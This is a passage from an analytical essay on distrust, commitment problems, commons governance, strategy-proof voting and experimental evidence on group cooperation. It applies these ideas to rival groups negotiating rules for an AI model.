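Whether B's attitude counts as distrust depends partly on the definition. Matthes (2015), in *On the Democratic Value of Distrust*, favours Hawley's account, which ties distrust to a commitment. Under that definition, B's attitude is distrust if A has promised an equal split. But A may not bother to promise anything. Fearon thinks a Russian offer of restraint in the Balkans before 1914 would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. Without a promise or some other commitment, B is only making a pessimistic prediction under Hawley's definition, though so far this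 is a dispute about what the word "distrust" means.

But the two kinds of case need different remedies. In an assurance game, a side that learns the other is well-meaning can safely cooperate. Here B already knows A's aims, so learning more about them changes nothing. Suppose a mediator convinced B that A would keep a promise of 50. B would wait for the shift and then get at most 30, when it could have expected 40, so giving up its accurate distrust would leave it at least 10 worse off. B needs something that changes what A can gain by breaking the promise, such as payment in advance, a limit on A's strength or a court that can enforce the agreement.

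The two problems overlap if A cares about keeping its word for its own sake. After promising an equal split, A could gain up to 40 by breaking the promise, because B would accept as little as 10. A would keep the promise if it counted breaking its word as a loss of more than 40. B would then need to find out how much A cares about keeping its word, which is a question about motives. Fearon accepts that doubts about motives can make commitment problems worse. But governments and companies change their leaders, so the conscience of the person who signs an agreement is a poor guide to what the organization will do after power has shifted.

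### Distrust as protection

Weak groups often have to deal with partners who can break a promise without serious consequences. Distrust can protect these groups from agreements that mostly serve the stronger side.

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls having more trust a "stupid aim". She would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. O'Neill suggests judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. Churches that followed her advice would ask whether the developer can train a model to follow the agreed text, reports its failures and has kept earlier promises.

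O'Neill explains in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that trustworthiness is hard to judge because people who lack it have to hide the fact. A group that waits for proof of bad faith may get that proof too late to act on it.

In *(White) Tyranny and The Democratic Value of Distrust*, Krishnamurthy goes further and argues that distrust can itself be good for a democracy. She takes her account of distrust from Martin Luther King's writing on the 1963 campaign against racial segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. On this account, distrusting people or an institution means being confident that they will not act justly.

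In the September before the campaign, King met the city's business leaders. Merchants promised to remove humiliating racial signs from their stores, and the movement halted its demonstrations. A few signs came down and then went back up, and the rest stayed up. This was a small-scale commitment problem, because the activists had given up their leverage before the merchants had kept their promise, which left the merchants little reason to keep it.

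The broken promise hardened King's distrust of white moderates, including those willing to negotiate. He and his supporters turned to sit-ins, marches and a boycott. A few days before Easter, a check found fewer than twenty Black customers in all the downtown stores. At the height of the campaign, 2,500 demonstrators were in jail at once, many of them children.

Until early May, the police commissioner, Bull Connor, had shown some restraint, but King thought this was only a tactic. Then hundreds of children marched, and Connor ordered the police and fire departments to turn high-pressure hoses on the protesters. Police clubbed children, and dogs attacked them. Pictures of the violence shocked the country, and new negotiations began on 4 May. President John F. Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill in June.

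Krishnamurthy compares King's distrust to the checks and balances that James Madison defended as protection against tyranny when the United States adopted its constitution. Those checks had failed to protect Black citizens from the white majority, and she argues that distrust partly made up for that failure by moving people to protest.

Her causal claim is hard to verify because she relies on one campaign and largely on King's own account of it. Matthes points out that people can be sure an institution is unjust and still rely on it, which may lead to apathy. He thinks distrust is more likely to move people to act when they also stop relying on the institution and resent it. The customers who joined the boycott did stop relying on the merchants. The failed truce before the campaign is better evidence for a narrower claim. The activists trusted the merchants enough to make an agreement, and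 it brought them almost nothing.

Police violence in Birmingham is also part of the history behind more recent distrust of the police. Krishnamurthy cites polls from around 2014 in which 40 per cent of Black Americans had very little confidence in the police not to use excessive force, and 46 per cent had very little confidence in them to treat Black and white people equally. She attributes much of this distrust to recent conduct, including unnecessary killings and the targeting of Black residents for traffic fines. In Ferguson, Missouri, where a police officer killed Michael Brown in 2014, fines and court fees made up about 10 per cent of the city's 2013 budget. The polls don't show how much of the distrust came from old abuses and how much from new ones, but recent events alone would have given people reasons for distrust.

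A police department that wanted to use AI to predict crime would be asking these residents to accept a new power for an institution they already distrust. In the anthology *Trust Issues*, Amrute, Caplan and colleagues observe that AI systems often have to be useful only to the institutions that use them, and not trustworthy to the people they affect. One of their examples is software that predicts prisoners' behaviour from the sound of their voices. Some communities respond by refusing a technology or by claiming control over their own data, and experts interviewed by Oguine and colleagues also called for such control. A community that controls its data has leverage because it still has something the other side needs. The Birmingham activists gave up that kind of leverage when they halted their demonstrations.

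### When distrust outlasts its cause

Distrust is hard to correct, so it can outlast a group's good reason for it. A group that still distrusts a reformed institution may reject agreements that would benefit its members, and the distrust is then itself an obstacle.

Misplaced distrust can do serious harm. O'Neill gives the example of the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Some parents, particularly in Germany and the UK, wrongly believed that the vaccine was more dangerous than measles, and put their own and other people's children at risk. These parents were mistaken from the start, but the harm would be just as great if their distrust had once been justified and had outlasted its cause.

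People who think distrust is mostly a symptom have to accept this, but they can reply that announcing a reform is only weak evidence of change, and that the change may be incomplete. The United States outlawed much of what King fought against within a few years of the Birmingham campaign, yet half a century later Ferguson was still raising money from court fines and fees.

Hawley's account offers a way to tell whether distrust still has grounds. As Matthes explains, it is appropriate to distrust people only over commitments they have. The police and the government were committed to treating citizens equally, and King had reason to expect them to break that commitment. A white citizen who distrusted other whites for not favouring their own race could not point to any such commitment. Residents who distrust a police department could therefore name the promises they expect it to break, such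 as a promise not to use an AI system to decide whom to fine. If the department then kept those promises for years, even when this cost it revenue, the residents' distrust would lose much of its basis.

The police department could speed this up by letting representatives chosen by the residents switch off its AI system at any time. That offer would make the department vulnerable to the residents, and would be a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it makes itself vulnerable to her in a similar way, by taking them back without asking questions. More paperwork would probably help less. A midwife told O'Neill that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby, and complicated reports are little use to people who cannot judge them.

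If residents still rejected the system after such an arrangement had worked for years without abuse, distrust would be a large part of the obstacle. Even then, they might reasonably take longer to be convinced than an outsider, who does not have to live with the police department's mistakes.

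## The view that groups can agree without trusting each other

Residents who can switch off a police department's AI system do not need to trust the police very much. Some scholars think much of the cooperation in large societies works this way. People deal with partners they distrust because a court, an inspector or a voting rule leaves those partners little to gain from cheating. If they are right, the churches and the civil-liberties federation could agree on a text for the AI model and still think badly of each other.

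In their book *Cooperation without trust?*, Cook, Hardin and Levi (2005) argue that people can cooperate without trusting each other. Their publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, summarizes some of their examples. In a small community, people keep agreements because they care about their reputations. Business partners can trade without trusting each other because the state enforces contracts. An employer who monitors a worker can give her great responsibility without necessarily trusting her.

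Part of the claim follows from Hardin's narrow definition of trust, since few people can expect a bank or a stranger to adopt their interests. If trust only means expecting others to keep their promises, the business partners do trust each other. But they expect this because of the court, and would expect much the same of a partner they knew to be dishonest.

A penalty reduces what a side gains from breaking an agreement. In the assurance game between the churches and the federation, keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if the other side is at least 2/3 likely to keep it too. If an independent tester catches every breach and the offender loses a deposit worth 1, breaking the agreement is worth 2 instead of 3 when the other side keeps it, and 1 instead of 2 when it doesn't. The threshold then falls to 1/3. Churches that think the federation is 50% likely to keep the agreement would have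 broken it without the penalty, but would now keep it. With any deposit above 2, each side does better to keep the agreement whatever it expects the other to do. If the tester catches only half of all breaches, the deposit has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

Cook and her co-authors also argue that distrust can help people cooperate, because it gives them a reason to build institutions that reduce their risks. Churches that trusted the federation completely might sign a vague text without asking for tests.

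### The fishermen of Alanya

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people who share a natural resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how fishing villages and irrigation communities manage fish or water that each member is tempted to overuse. In her review *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, she points to many field studies in which users made their own rules, sometimes with outside help, when central authorities did not prevent them. Many theorists had assumed that such people would ruin the resource unless the state took it over or divided it into private property.

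*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) includes the case of the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey. According to the SES Library, a collection of case studies, the number of fishermen using nets there grew from 1960. They crowded the better sites and set their nets so close together that they cut off each other's fish, causing severe conflict. The fishermen worked out a remedy over about 15 years.

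Each September, the fishermen listed everyone eligible to fish and every usable site. The sites were spaced so that a net at one would not block the fish from the next. The fishermen drew lots for their starting sites. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January and one site west every day after that, because the fish migrate along the coast and then turn back. This gave every boat a turn at the best sites.

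Under the rotation, the fishermen also did most of the policing. A fisherman whose turn it was at a good site was sure to go there early, and if he found another boat on it, he had good reason to defend his turn. The others backed him because their own turns depended on the same rule. They settled the few breaches among themselves at the coffeehouse. Each man only had to believe that the others would turn up on days when they could expect a good catch, not that they had good character.

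Kaivanto (2018), who analyses Alanya alongside fisheries in Newfoundland and on the French Mediterranean, argues that where some sites yield far more than others, a lottery enforces itself only if the rules have further features. Suppose one site yields 10 a day and another yields 2. If a single draw settled the whole season, the boat with the worse site would get 2 every day and have little to lose by invading the better one. With daily rotation, both boats average 6, and a boat that takes the better site out of turn risks losing its own days there.

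Ostrom found that in the systems that lasted, users typically watched each other or employed guards who answered to them. They punished first offences lightly and raised the penalty for serious or repeated ones, which she called graduated sanctions. Even a small fine shows the offender, and everyone who hears of it, that the guards are catching people. This matters because many users will follow a rule as long as others do too. A heavy fine on someone who broke the rule once in an emergency would mostly cause resentment. Under a similar scheme, the federation might have to apologise publicly after its first attempt to lobby the developer in secret, and might lose a seat on the panel that interprets the text after its third.

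Such rules do not always emerge. Ostrom gives a chapter to failed and fragile institutions, including two other Turkish fisheries whose problems continued. In one of these, Bodrum, small boats, trawlers and charter boats competed for the same waters. Fishermen at the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon, by contrast, patrol their own boundaries and have apparently kept their catch sustainable, but the SES Library describes them as fairly homogeneous. They all belong to one cooperative, which has exclusive rights to the fish under Turkish law. The Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* points out that Ostrom developed many of her ideas in small, tight-knit communities.

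Ostrom's cases are good evidence that people can follow a rule without much trust when they can see breaches and everyone gains from the rule. The fishermen of Alanya, for example, all wanted fish and could see when a boat was in the wrong place. The cases are weaker evidence about groups that cannot agree on what the rule should be. The churches and the federation want different things from the model, and its developer could change its behavior without either of them noticing.

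### Voting rules that do not reward exaggeration

When groups choose a rule, each may gain by exaggerating what it wants. Some voting methods remove that incentive. Suppose three groups must decide how permissive a model should be, on a scale from 0 (it refuses almost every sensitive request) to 100 (it refuses almost none). The groups want 40, 60 and 70.

| What the groups report | Average | Median |
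|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 70 | 56.7 | 60 |
| 40, 60, 100 | 66.7 | 60 |
| 0, 60, 100 | 53.3 | 60 |

If the groups take the average of their reports, honest reports give 56.7. The group that wants 70 can report 100 and raise the result to 66.7. The group that wants 40 can then report 0 and lower it to 53.3. If the group that wants 60 then reports 80, the result is 60, and no group can do better by changing its report. The result is reasonable, but all three groups have lied to reach it, which confirms any doubts they already had about each other's honesty.

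Suppose three groups want 40, 60 and 70, and the decision is the median of the numbers they report. If everyone is honest, the result is 60. The group that wants 70 can't raise it by reporting 100, because 60 is still the middle number, and reporting less than 60 would lower it. Likewise, the group that wants 40 can't lower the result by reporting less, and reporting more than 60 would raise it. The group that wants 60 already gets it. No group can gain by lying, whatever the others report, so none has to guess whether the others are being honest.

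The median has this property only if preferences are single-peaked on one dimension. This means that all the options lie along a single scale, and each group has one favourite point and likes results less as they move away from it in either direction. Many value questions don't meet this condition. The group that wants 70 might like 60 least of all, because a half-permissive model has to judge for itself whom to help. If the group would prefer a strict model at 40, it could gain by falsely reporting 40 as its favourite, which would make the median 40.

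Most real agreements also cover several questions at once. The churches might accept frank answers about contraception only if the developer checks users' ages. If the groups vote on frankness and age checks separately, the churches cannot say how much frankness they want until they know the result of the vote on age checks. Changing the voting rule will not solve this in general. Suppose voters may rank the possible outcomes in any order, and at least three outcomes can win. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any voting rule that doesn't use chance will then either let a single voter decide or sometimes reward voters for misreporting their preferences.

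The median also doesn't depend on how far the losing groups are from the result. The group that wants 40 would get 60 even if it wanted 0 and considered anything higher a catastrophe. Such a group may prefer to bargain, even if the bargaining is dishonest, because it could then trade a point it cares little about for one it cares about a lot.

### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

Groups that cannot agree on principles can sometimes agree on particular cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle what to do and leave their reasons aside. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example, since its drafters accepted a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from. Such agreements are most useful when the practical problem is urgent and the deeper dispute is unlikely to end soon.

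The churches and the federation might both want the model to encourage a fifteen-year-old who thinks she is pregnant to talk to an adult she trusts. The churches may care most about the family's role in her upbringing, and the federation about her health. Neither has to persuade the other, or even find out whether the other's stated reason is sincere. The method therefore appeals to groups that doubt each other's motives.

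Some AI policy researchers have proposed an agreement of this kind between two camps in their own field. One camp works mainly on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and the other on the risks of much more capable systems. If they quarrel in public, policymakers may treat them as rival interest groups and listen to neither. But both camps have reasons to want research on when companies cut corners or how an industry captures its regulator. Supporters contrast nanotechnology, which suffered from a bitter public debate in 2003, with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on shared standards for work on recombinant DNA.

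A few chosen examples cannot show that the method works between hostile groups. Most of the scientists at Asilomar came from related fields, and the two AI camps may differ more over priorities than over what is right. The deeper difficulty is that the churches' reason and the federation's reason may support different answers in a case nobody foresaw, such as when the girl says that she is afraid of her parents and that everyone she trusts would tell them.

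Agreeing on a clause without agreeing on its purpose is a particular problem for model constitutions based on principles, because the model has to apply them to situations that nobody listed in advance. Applying a clause to a new situation requires some idea of what it is for, and the churches and the federation would have reached agreement by leaving that out. They could write a long list of specific cases instead, but the model would still have to handle cases that aren't on the list.

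### Coexistence without shared values

Some researchers ask for even less agreement. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree about ethics. They note that many disagreements persist however educated people are. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, an image they borrow from the philosopher Richard Rorty. The patches are communities with different values, and the stitches holding them together are conventions, institutions and negotiation.

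Traffic laws let strangers cross a city safely even though they are going to different places. People who dislike a rule or a judge's ruling may still comply because they think the procedure behind it is valid, because the state would force them to, or because they are following established practice. Powerful people may uphold a system because they benefit from it. A society can therefore hold together while many of its members only behave as if they agreed with its rules.

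For AI, Leibo and colleagues propose many specialized systems instead of a single one for everybody. A developer could keep basic safety limits in an underlying model, and communities could adapt that model to their own norms. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over what counts as appropriate. The churches could then use one version for their schools, and the federation's members another.

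Separate versions would leave the two sides with much less to agree on, but they would still have to settle what limits apply to every version and who decides which version a church member's daughter gets on her own phone. Leibo and colleagues recognize that communities' norms often affect outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They expect courts, legislatures and habits of compromise to deal with such cases, so the groups need at least some shared institutions.

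An arrangement can also be stable without being fair. The paper cites federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States as an example of useful coercion. But coercion and habit had also kept segregation in place for decades, and the Black citizens who lived under it had not agreed to it. The quilt argument gives good reasons to think that people can live together without sharing values, but it is less helpful for distinguishing a fair settlement from one that the weaker side cannot escape.

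Leibo and colleagues accept that distrust can do harm, because a promising plan for AI safety may never get started if important parties hesitate for fear that others won't join. This is the same problem as in the assurance game. They also regard the concentration of overwhelming power in one group or coalition as the critical failure. Arrangements that hold while power is spread widely may not bind a group that has grown more powerful than the rest, so the argument still faces the commitment problem that Fearon described.

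### Agreeing on a fair procedure

A group that loses a vote may accept the result if it thinks the procedure was fair. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) builds an account of AI alignment on this idea. He argues that familiar aims, such as making AI helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance for systems that affect many parties, and neglect the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. He would align AI with whatever principles a fair process produces.

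Besides citizens' assemblies, groups could also use the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023). People who did not know their position were more likely than those who did to choose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and to endorse those principles on reflection. Greater concern for fairness, rather than political orientation or attitudes to risk, explained the difference.

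These results suggest that a procedure can change what people choose without making them trust each other. But an experimenter can control what participants know about their position, and no one can do this in a real negotiation, where people already know theirs. A negotiator for the churches could imagine herself behind a veil of ignorance, but the federation would have to take her word that she had really tried.

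LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, replies that an agreed procedure doesn't remove other sources of misalignment. The procedure can help settle whose wishes count, but a developer may still train the system on a poor substitute for what people want, and people may be unable to see or check what the system does. LaCroix also doubts that real procedures can be fully legitimate, because people with more power, expertise and information will always have more influence.

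His example of predictive policing shows how a fair vote can lead to a result the voters did not choose. In it, a town's residents and police agree, in a fair vote, to use AI to reduce crime. The developer cannot train the system on crimes that have not happened yet, so it uses records of past arrests, which are a better measure of where the police have been than of crime. The system then sends more officers to streets that already had many. They make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction.

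This limits the fair-process view without refuting it. Gabriel's account concerns which principles to choose, and a developer can choose good principles but still build a system that doesn't follow them. LaCroix himself treats fair procedures as useful for reducing conflict over authority. But he also claims that for sufficiently complex objectives, nobody can measure misalignment even in principle. If he is right, the kind of monitoring that worked at Alanya will often be impossible for AI.

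That claim seems too strong for the more specific parts of an agreement. Both sides could ask the model the same thousand questions about assisted dying and count the answers that break the clause. Failures to respect a religious upbringing would be much harder to count, because the two sides would disagree about which answers were failures.

### Who runs the procedure

A procedure needs people to run it, and groups that distrust each other may also distrust those people. Even with a median, someone has to decide who votes. If the group that wants 70 splits into three organizations and each gets a vote, the reports become 40, 60, 70, 70 and 70, and the median rises from 60 to 70. Someone also has to decide what a setting of 60 means and train the model to match it.

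Doubts about the enforcer can stop a group from signing an agreement. Suppose each side puts down a deposit worth 3, but the churches believe that the panel would punish them for a breach and overlook one by the federation. They think there is a 0.5 chance that the federation will act in good faith. If they sign, they do best by keeping the agreement, which is worth 2 to them on average. If having no agreement is also worth 2, they have no reason to sign. If they thought the panel would punish both sides equally, they could expect the federation to keep the agreement, and signing would be worth 4.

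So the penalty lets the churches stop worrying about the federation only if they trust the panel. This can still be an improvement, because they might need to trust the panel only to compare the model's answers with a text, whereas relying on the federation's good faith means trusting it over everything it might do with a vague phrase. The two sides can also avoid relying on a single body. Each could hire its own testers, much as rival states inspect each other's weapons, and each could choose one panel member and let those two choose a third. In Alanya, the fishermen with the most to lose did the checking, so there was no separate inspector to distrust.

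Groups may also accept someone's power over them if they can challenge how that person uses it. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that people seem to have good reason to accept public health officials' contested decisions, because democratic institutions oversee the officials and the officials can give reasons that others can dispute. Under a similar arrangement for AI, groups would need to trust that they can get mistakes corrected, even if they do not trust whoever made them. But a right to complain does little good if the body that hears complaints has an interest in rejecting them. In Ferguson, residents who wanted to contest a fine had to go to a court that raised money for the city.

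The developer is harder to replace than a panel or a tester, because the churches and the federation can each examine the finished model but cannot each train it. Their testers can find answers that break the agreement, but they cannot try every question users will ask over the next few years. Both sides still have to rely on the developer's skill and good faith for the questions the testers miss.

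## Does trust make groups cooperate?

A group that comes to expect cooperation from another should cooperate more if distrust is the main obstacle, but may take advantage of the other group if the obstacle is conflict. Researchers have tested both predictions in hundreds of experiments, mostly with strangers playing for small sums.

### Expecting others to cooperate

*Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) combined 212 results from studies dated 1960 to 2011 and covering 28 countries. In each study, people chose between helping others and serving themselves. Most played a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. Some researchers asked players what they expected their partners to do, and others measured generalized trust with a questionnaire.

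| What the studies compared with cooperation | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Generalized trust | 0.26 |
| Expectations about the partner | 0.58 |
| Expectations, in games between individuals | 0.60 |
| Expectations, in games between groups | 0.43 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. It is about a third for expectations and only 7 per cent for generalized trust. A survey of trust in strangers would therefore be little help in predicting whether the churches will keep an agreement with the civil-liberties federation. Asking the churches what they expect the federation to do would be more useful.

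The strong link with expectations is surprising at first, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma earns most by cheating whatever the partner does. Suppose that breaking an agreement the other side keeps is worth 5 to the churches instead of 3. Their assurance game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, since they would get only 4 by keeping the agreement. But if cheating an honest partner would trouble their consciences as much as losing 2, that outcome is again worth only 3 to them. This makes it an assurance game again, and they will keep the agreement if they think the federation is at least 2/3 likely to do so. Many players seem to think this way.

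Trust also mattered more when the conflict of interest was larger. Balliet and Van Lange measured the conflict with an index that Rapoport proposed in 1967, where a lower number means a larger conflict. The index is the gain from both sides cooperating rather than both cheating, divided by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. For the churches this is (4 − 2)/(5 − 0), or 0.4. If cheating an honest partner were worth 8 instead of 5, the index would fall to 0.25. The correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.65 in games with an index of 0.33, and 0.45 in games with an index of 0.50.

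Balliet and Van Lange attribute this to people's motives. People may cooperate for selfish reasons, such as making a good impression, when they have little to gain from cheating. When they have a lot to gain, cooperation depends more on goodwill, and people with goodwill hold back if they doubt that their partner shares it.

This supports the view that distrust is the main obstacle, because it suggests that distrust does the most harm where the temptation to cheat is greatest. But the index only measures the temptation to cheat on an arrangement that both sides prefer to mutual cheating. The two medical associations that disagree about assisted dying have no such arrangement, so the index does not apply to their conflict.

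### Whether expectations cause cooperation

Expectations and cooperation could be correlated even if trust had no effect. People who intend to cheat may assume that others intend to cheat too, and those who have already cheated may tell themselves that their partner would have done the same.

Balliet and Van Lange doubt that projection and after-the-fact excuses explain the whole link between expectations and cooperation. The correlation between players' social motives and their expectations was only 0.32 across 26 studies, weaker than it should be if players simply projected their own motives onto their partners. Expectations were also linked to cooperation about as strongly when researchers asked about them before the choice (0.58) as when they asked afterwards (0.55). This is evidence against the idea that players made up their expectations later to excuse their choices, though a player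 may have decided to cheat before anyone asked her what she expected.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed what players expected. Balliet and Van Lange report that these changes strongly affected cooperation in several kinds of dilemma. Yoder and Haynes's experiment, which randomly assigned trust, found a result in the same direction. Together, these findings make it reasonably clear that trust can make individuals cooperate.

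The evidence that trust makes people cooperate is weaker for groups. Only 20 of the 212 results came from games between groups, and the link between expectations and cooperation was weaker in those games. The difference fell just short of statistical significance in an analysis that controlled for other features of the studies. It is still worth taking seriously, because groups behave differently from individuals even when they face the same choices.

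### Why groups compete more than individuals

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviews 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in situations where players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Groups were generally more competitive than individuals, which the paper attributes to greater fear and greed.

In the churches' prisoner's dilemma, a side can cheat either out of fear of getting 0 or out of greed for 5 instead of 4. Reassurance removes the fear, but a greedy group also learns from it that the other side is easy to exploit.

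The gap between groups and individuals was larger when experimenters made the opponent always cooperate than when they made it reciprocate. A group has little to fear from an opponent that always cooperates, so greed is a more likely reason than fear for competing with it. The gap was also larger when group members decided jointly, when participants could communicate freely and when the conflict of interest was severe. These last three conditions are normal in negotiations about technology.

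Reinders Folmer et al. list three sources of this greed: members feel obliged to benefit their own group, they can hide behind it, and they encourage each other to compete. A church negotiator who would be ashamed to trick a neighbour might put a vague phrase into the agreement because she thinks she owes it to her congregation.

In a 2005 experiment that Balliet and Van Lange describe, Chester Insko and colleagues led some groups to see themselves as similar to their opponents. Each group could cooperate, cheat or withdraw for a small payment, so a group that was only afraid could withdraw safely. Groups that felt similar to their opponents expected more cooperation from them. Individuals who expect cooperation often cooperate too, but these groups tended to exploit it by competing.

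This is a serious problem for attempts to solve disputes by raising trust alone. If the federation behaved like Insko's groups, believing that the churches were honest would make it more likely to cheat them.

The size of the problem depends on the game. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes* (Wolf, Insko and colleagues, 2008) reports that most research on this difference between groups and individuals had used the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can gain by cheating a cooperative partner. In an assurance game, a group that trusts its partner gains nothing by cheating, unless it cares more about beating the other side than about its own result. So it is worth finding out how much the churches and the federation would each gain by cheating the other before trying to build trust between them.

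### Favouring one's own group

People may cooperate less with other groups because they dislike them, prefer their own group or expect outsiders to treat them worse. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined experiments that compared how people treat members of their own group and members of other groups. On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with their own group. If cooperation follows a normal curve, a random person dealing with their own group would be more cooperative than a random person dealing with outsiders about 59 per cent of the time. People still cooperate a lot with other groups despite this difference.

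The effect of favouritism was 0.19 when players handed out money and the recipients could do nothing in return, and 0.42 when each player's result depended on what the other did. Favouritism was also stronger when both players knew which groups they belonged to than when only one did, and stronger when they chose at the same time than when they took turns. This suggests that players' expectations of each other play a large part. Someone who only liked her own group better would have little reason to care whether her partner knew they shared a group. When players take turns, the one who goes second does not have to guess what the first will do.

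The studies suggested that people were favouring their own group more than trying to harm the other. Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues (2026), in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, found partly different behaviour in a stag hunt, a form of assurance game. Favouritism was again associated with higher expectations of one's own group, but players also cooperated less with members of the other group than with strangers whose group they did not know. Existing theory does not explain this second result and earlier studies have seldom observed it, so other researchers would need to repeat it before anyone could rely on it much. If they confirm it, merely learning that someone belongs to the other group can reduce cooperation even when both would gain from it.

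Nationality has a similar effect in most of the world. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, ran an online experiment with 18,411 people. Each participant played 12 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a different partner from their own country, from another country or of unknown nationality. In each round, both players received ten units and could give any number to the other, and the experimenters doubled whatever they gave. If both gave everything, each ended with 20. If one gave everything and the other gave nothing, the giver ended with nothing and the other with 30.

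Participants gave more to people from their own country in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, smaller than in the earlier meta-analysis. Participants also expected more from their compatriots, and these expectations correlated with the favouritism.

In half of the rounds, Romano and colleagues told participants that they would publish their choices online under a pseudonym. This made people more generous but did not change how much they favoured their own country. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017), in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, had also found that concern for reputation increased cooperation with both compatriots and foreigners. Publicity may therefore help the churches and the federation cooperate without making either prefer the other to its own members.

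Ross and Pisor argue in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* that favouring one's own group is not universal, and that perceived unfairness and unequal status can trigger hostility in diverse societies. This is compatible with the 42-nation result, since people may favour their compatriots almost everywhere but still differ in how they treat other ethnic groups at home.

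### The Kampala experiments

Many studies have linked ethnic diversity to poor provision of public goods, such as drains and safe streets, which benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them. To find out why, Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (*Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, 2007) ran a series of games designed to separate three kinds of explanation. The players were a random sample of 300 people from a slum area of Kampala, Uganda.

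One kind of explanation concerns preferences. People of the same ethnic group may want the same things, or may care more about each other's welfare. A second kind concerns what Habyarimana and colleagues call technology, the practical means of working together. Members of the same group may communicate more easily, or find it easier to track each other down. The third kind, strategy selection, concerns what people do when they could either cooperate or cheat. Members of the same group may cooperate because they expect each other to do so and to punish anyone who doesn't.

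To test whether people cared more about their own group, the researchers had players divide money between themselves and others whose pictures they saw. When the choice was anonymous, players were no more generous to people of their own ethnicity than to others. When the recipients could see who had made the choice, the players who had been most selfish became more generous towards their own group. They apparently expected their own group, but not outsiders, to hold them to a standard of fairness.

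The researchers used other games to test the practical explanations. Pairs from the same ethnic group were not clearly better at solving puzzles together. But participants asked to find a particular person in the city succeeded more often if that person shared their ethnicity. This matters for punishment because people have to find a cheat before they can shame or fine them.

The researchers found the most support for strategy selection as an explanation for the cooperation, and some support for the idea that people can find members of their own group more easily. They found no evidence that shared tastes or greater affection explained it. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Ethnic Identity, Collective Action and Conflict* concludes that apparent ethnic favouritism is a set of norms of reciprocity, which may be easier to change than deep antipathy.

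If neighbours are collecting money to clear a blocked drain, a woman may doubt that a man from another ethnic group will pay. She may be right, because she does not know his relatives and so cannot complain to them if he doesn't. Persuading her to think better of him would not change what he does. He might pay if the collector published the names of everyone who had paid, and she could then come to trust him. The Kampala results therefore support the views that expectations matter and that penalties can make cooperation possible.

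The games are weaker evidence than they may seem against the view that groups fail to agree because they want different things. Everyone on the street wants a clear drain, whereas the churches and the federation want different answers from an AI model. The games also cannot show how much weak cooperation between neighbours contributes to differences in public services across whole countries. *Segregation, Ethnic Favoritism, and the Strategic Targeting of Local Public Goods* offers a different explanation for Malawi. Where ethnic groups live apart, politicians can build things that mostly benefit their own group, so the supply of public goods depends on where people live and who holds office. Within countries, even the link between diversity and poorer public services is uncertain. *Ethnic Heterogeneity and Public Goods Provision in Zambia* (2014) calls the within-country evidence inconclusive,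 and its results for Zambian districts challenge the usual belief that diversity does harm.

### Institutions as a cause of trust

A tax office that treats everyone alike could make people more trusting and, separately, make cheating less profitable. Trust and cooperation would then rise together even if trust had no effect on cooperation. Rothstein's argument that trust comes "from above" is consistent with this possibility, so comparing trusting and distrustful countries cannot isolate the effect of trust.

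In their 42-nation experiment, Romano and colleagues found no relation between how much people favoured their compatriots and their country's rule of law or government effectiveness. This favouritism was 0.40 standard deviations in Canada, for example, and 0.06 in Nigeria. But no court could enforce anything in these anonymous games, so institutions could only have affected behaviour through the habits people brought with them. The result is little evidence of how people behave when a court is available.

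Some causes of trust may be much older than current institutions. *The shadow of the family* reports that how much power older generations held over younger ones in pre-industrial European families predicts how much people trust outsiders today. If family customs shaped both trust and institutions, a new AI regulator would be unlikely to change either quickly.

Penalties and rewards can also produce cooperation without producing trust. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange found in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* that both increase cooperation. Balliet and Van Lange give the example of an Amsterdam bicycle shop that holds something valuable from each customer until the customer returns the bicycle. The shop gets its bicycles back but learns little about who would have returned them without a deposit. They also cite experiments in which trust and cooperation fell after researchers removed incentives.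 So a deposit may keep the churches and the federation honest for ten years but leave them no better prepared to cooperate when it lapses.

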